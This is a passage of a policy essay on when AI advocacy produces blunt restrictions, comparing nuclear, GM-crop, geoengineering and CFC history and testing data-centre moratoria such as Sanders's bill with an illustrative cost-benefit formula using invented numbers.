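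European campaigners did more to restrict genetically modified crops. By 1999 governments had stopped approving new ones regardless of each crop's risks, a blunt restriction. Shoppers noticed little loss because ordinary food stayed on the shelves, while farmers in the United States kept planting the crops. In 2021 Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe, objected to a Harvard project on dimming sunlight to cool the Earth. The project put its first test flight on hold, although the flight would have released no particles. A university has less money at stake than an AI company and cares more about a public letter, so advocates can learn little from this case about OpenAI or Google.

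The campaign against CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, led to much more targeted rules. American regulators began in the 1970s with spray cans, where substitutes were easy to find. Governments agreed on wider cuts in 1987 and tightened them later. Scientists could measure the ozone layer, which gave everyone a common metric of the kind Leicht finds missing in AI. Manufacturers also came to see that they could profit from selling replacements. AI developers have no comparable product to sell, unless buyers start to pay more for systems that outsiders have checked.

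### Testing a crude limit with numbers

Critics attack Sanders's data centre bill for opposite reasons. Koopman and Frazier write in *The problem with pausing data centers* that pausing data centres means pausing AI. Nat Purser, a policy advocate who shares many of Sanders's concerns, argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that the bill would not constrain AI enough. When Singapore stopped allowing new data centres from 2019 to 2022, large American companies committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Weapons programmes need rare materials that governments can guard, whereas a data centre needs land, power, cooling, cables and chips, of which only the best chips are easy to control.

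A simple test shows why this disagreement matters so much. A restriction is worth having if

p × s × H > C

where p is the probability of the harm without the restriction, s is the share of that risk the restriction removes, H is the size of the harm, and C is everything the restriction costs, including lost benefits. All the numbers below are invented.

Suppose frontier AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The expected harm, p × H, is then $1 trillion.

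| | National limit that mostly holds | Local limits that companies avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk removed (s) | 10% | 0.4% |
| Expected benefit (p × s × H) | $100 billion | $4 billion |
| Cost (C) | $60 billion | $10 billion |
| Worth having? | Yes | No |

The national limit's benefits exceed its costs even if much of what it stops is harmless, because the harm at stake is so large that removing a tenth of the risk outweighs the waste. The local limits fail this test. They block 20 percent of construction, but companies build 98 percent of the blocked capacity elsewhere, so only 0.4 percent disappears. Assuming that risk falls in proportion to computing capacity, the local limits would break even if companies moved 95 percent of the blocked capacity. If companies moved only 90 percent, the benefit would be $20 billion and would exceed the costs.

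A very large H can therefore make almost any restriction look worthwhile, but only if s is above zero. If companies moved to places with weaker oversight and the total risk rose by half a percent, the local limits would add $5 billion of expected harm to their $10 billion cost. People who believe the stakes are enormous therefore have particular reason to be careful about where the activity moves.

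Leicht's concern about crude politics fits into the test as an extra cost. Suppose a better law would remove 20 percent of the risk, and enacting the crude national limit lowers that law's chances by 10 percentage points. The expected loss is 2 percent of the risk, or $20 billion, and the crude limit still passes the test. If enacting it lowers the better law's chances by 25 points, the loss is $50 billion and the crude limit fails. McCoy would instead expect an early fight to bring in allies who make the better law easier to pass.

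The same test explains why people who agree about nuclear history disagree about AI. Barnett thinks p is fairly low. In 2023 he pointed out that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and that arguments predicting catastrophe lacked evidence from real systems. The breach at Hugging Face is some evidence of that kind, though it was far from a catastrophe. Barnett also thinks C is very high, because a long halt would delay cures and wealth for everyone now alive.

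AI Impacts disagrees mainly about C. It quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent. He put the chance that the world would be dead or in steep decline within a century without AI at more than 50 percent. Anyone who believes the second figure will find a permanent halt hard to justify, but AI Impacts thinks none of the dangers he lists comes close to 50 percent.

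H depends on ethics as well as facts. Barnett cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, because extinction would prevent so many future people from ever living. Barnett gives more weight to people who already exist, which makes H smaller and C larger. This disagreement doesn't arise with reactors, because even the worst reactor accident harms a limited number of people. Closing working German reactors could therefore fail the test while an equally blunt limit on frontier AI passed it.

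### When should advocates expect crude rules?

The nuclear record and these other cases suggest that crude rules are most likely when several of the following conditions hold:

- The people deciding can answer only yes or no.
- Refusing the technology costs them little that they can see.
- An accident happens before anyone has worked out a narrower response.
- One party owns the issue and wants a victory its voters will recognise.
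- Nobody has a practical way to end the restriction.

Local votes on data centres already meet the first two conditions, although many of the 2026 measures had size thresholds or end dates. Advocates can help write such limits into a ballot measure, but they can do very little about the second condition, because a town that refuses a data centre keeps its access to AI.

Advocates cannot choose when an accident happens, but they can prepare for one. After Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators could see fairly clearly what to fix. The lesson often drawn from that accident, that laws passed afterward will miss the real problem unless specialists have proposals ready, is therefore too pessimistic about that case. An AI accident may be much harder to reconstruct, so useful preparation would include a duty to keep records and independent investigators with the right to see them, as well as draft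 laws.

Advocates have more influence over partisanship, at least early on. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* attributes part of the environmental movement's later weakness to its own choices. Environmentalists worked closely with rising Democrats and neglected potential Republican allies. They and their allies also fought for poorly designed measures and lost, including a 1993 energy tax that exempted favoured industries and did not specifically target greenhouse gases. The article advises activists to find allies in both parties and avoid taking positions on unrelated subjects. It also notes that local disputes are useful because they produce alliances across party lines.

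By this standard, Sanders's bill is risky. Asterisk points out that the pause would last until Congress had dealt with electricity rates, subsidies, union labour, job losses and local vetoes, as well as government review of AI products. The bill's size and power thresholds would also cover some data centres used for ordinary business computing. Purser thinks a bill led by progressives could turn AI safety into a left-wing cause, though she says it might also push Republicans to think harder about AI safety. *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders’s Data Center Bill* defends the bill, calling it full of good ideas and suggesting that its critics haven't read it.

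Advocates probably have the most control over how a restriction ends, because someone has to write the clause that ends it and few voters will object to a sensible one. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls for a "time-bound" halt that would give states and local governments time to write rules, and cites the Sanders bill as a strong example. But the draft text of that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), sets no end date. The halt would last until Congress passes the laws the bill requires, which could take one year or thirty. An expiry date would shift the burden of winning another vote from opponents who want to end the halt to supporters who want to keep it.
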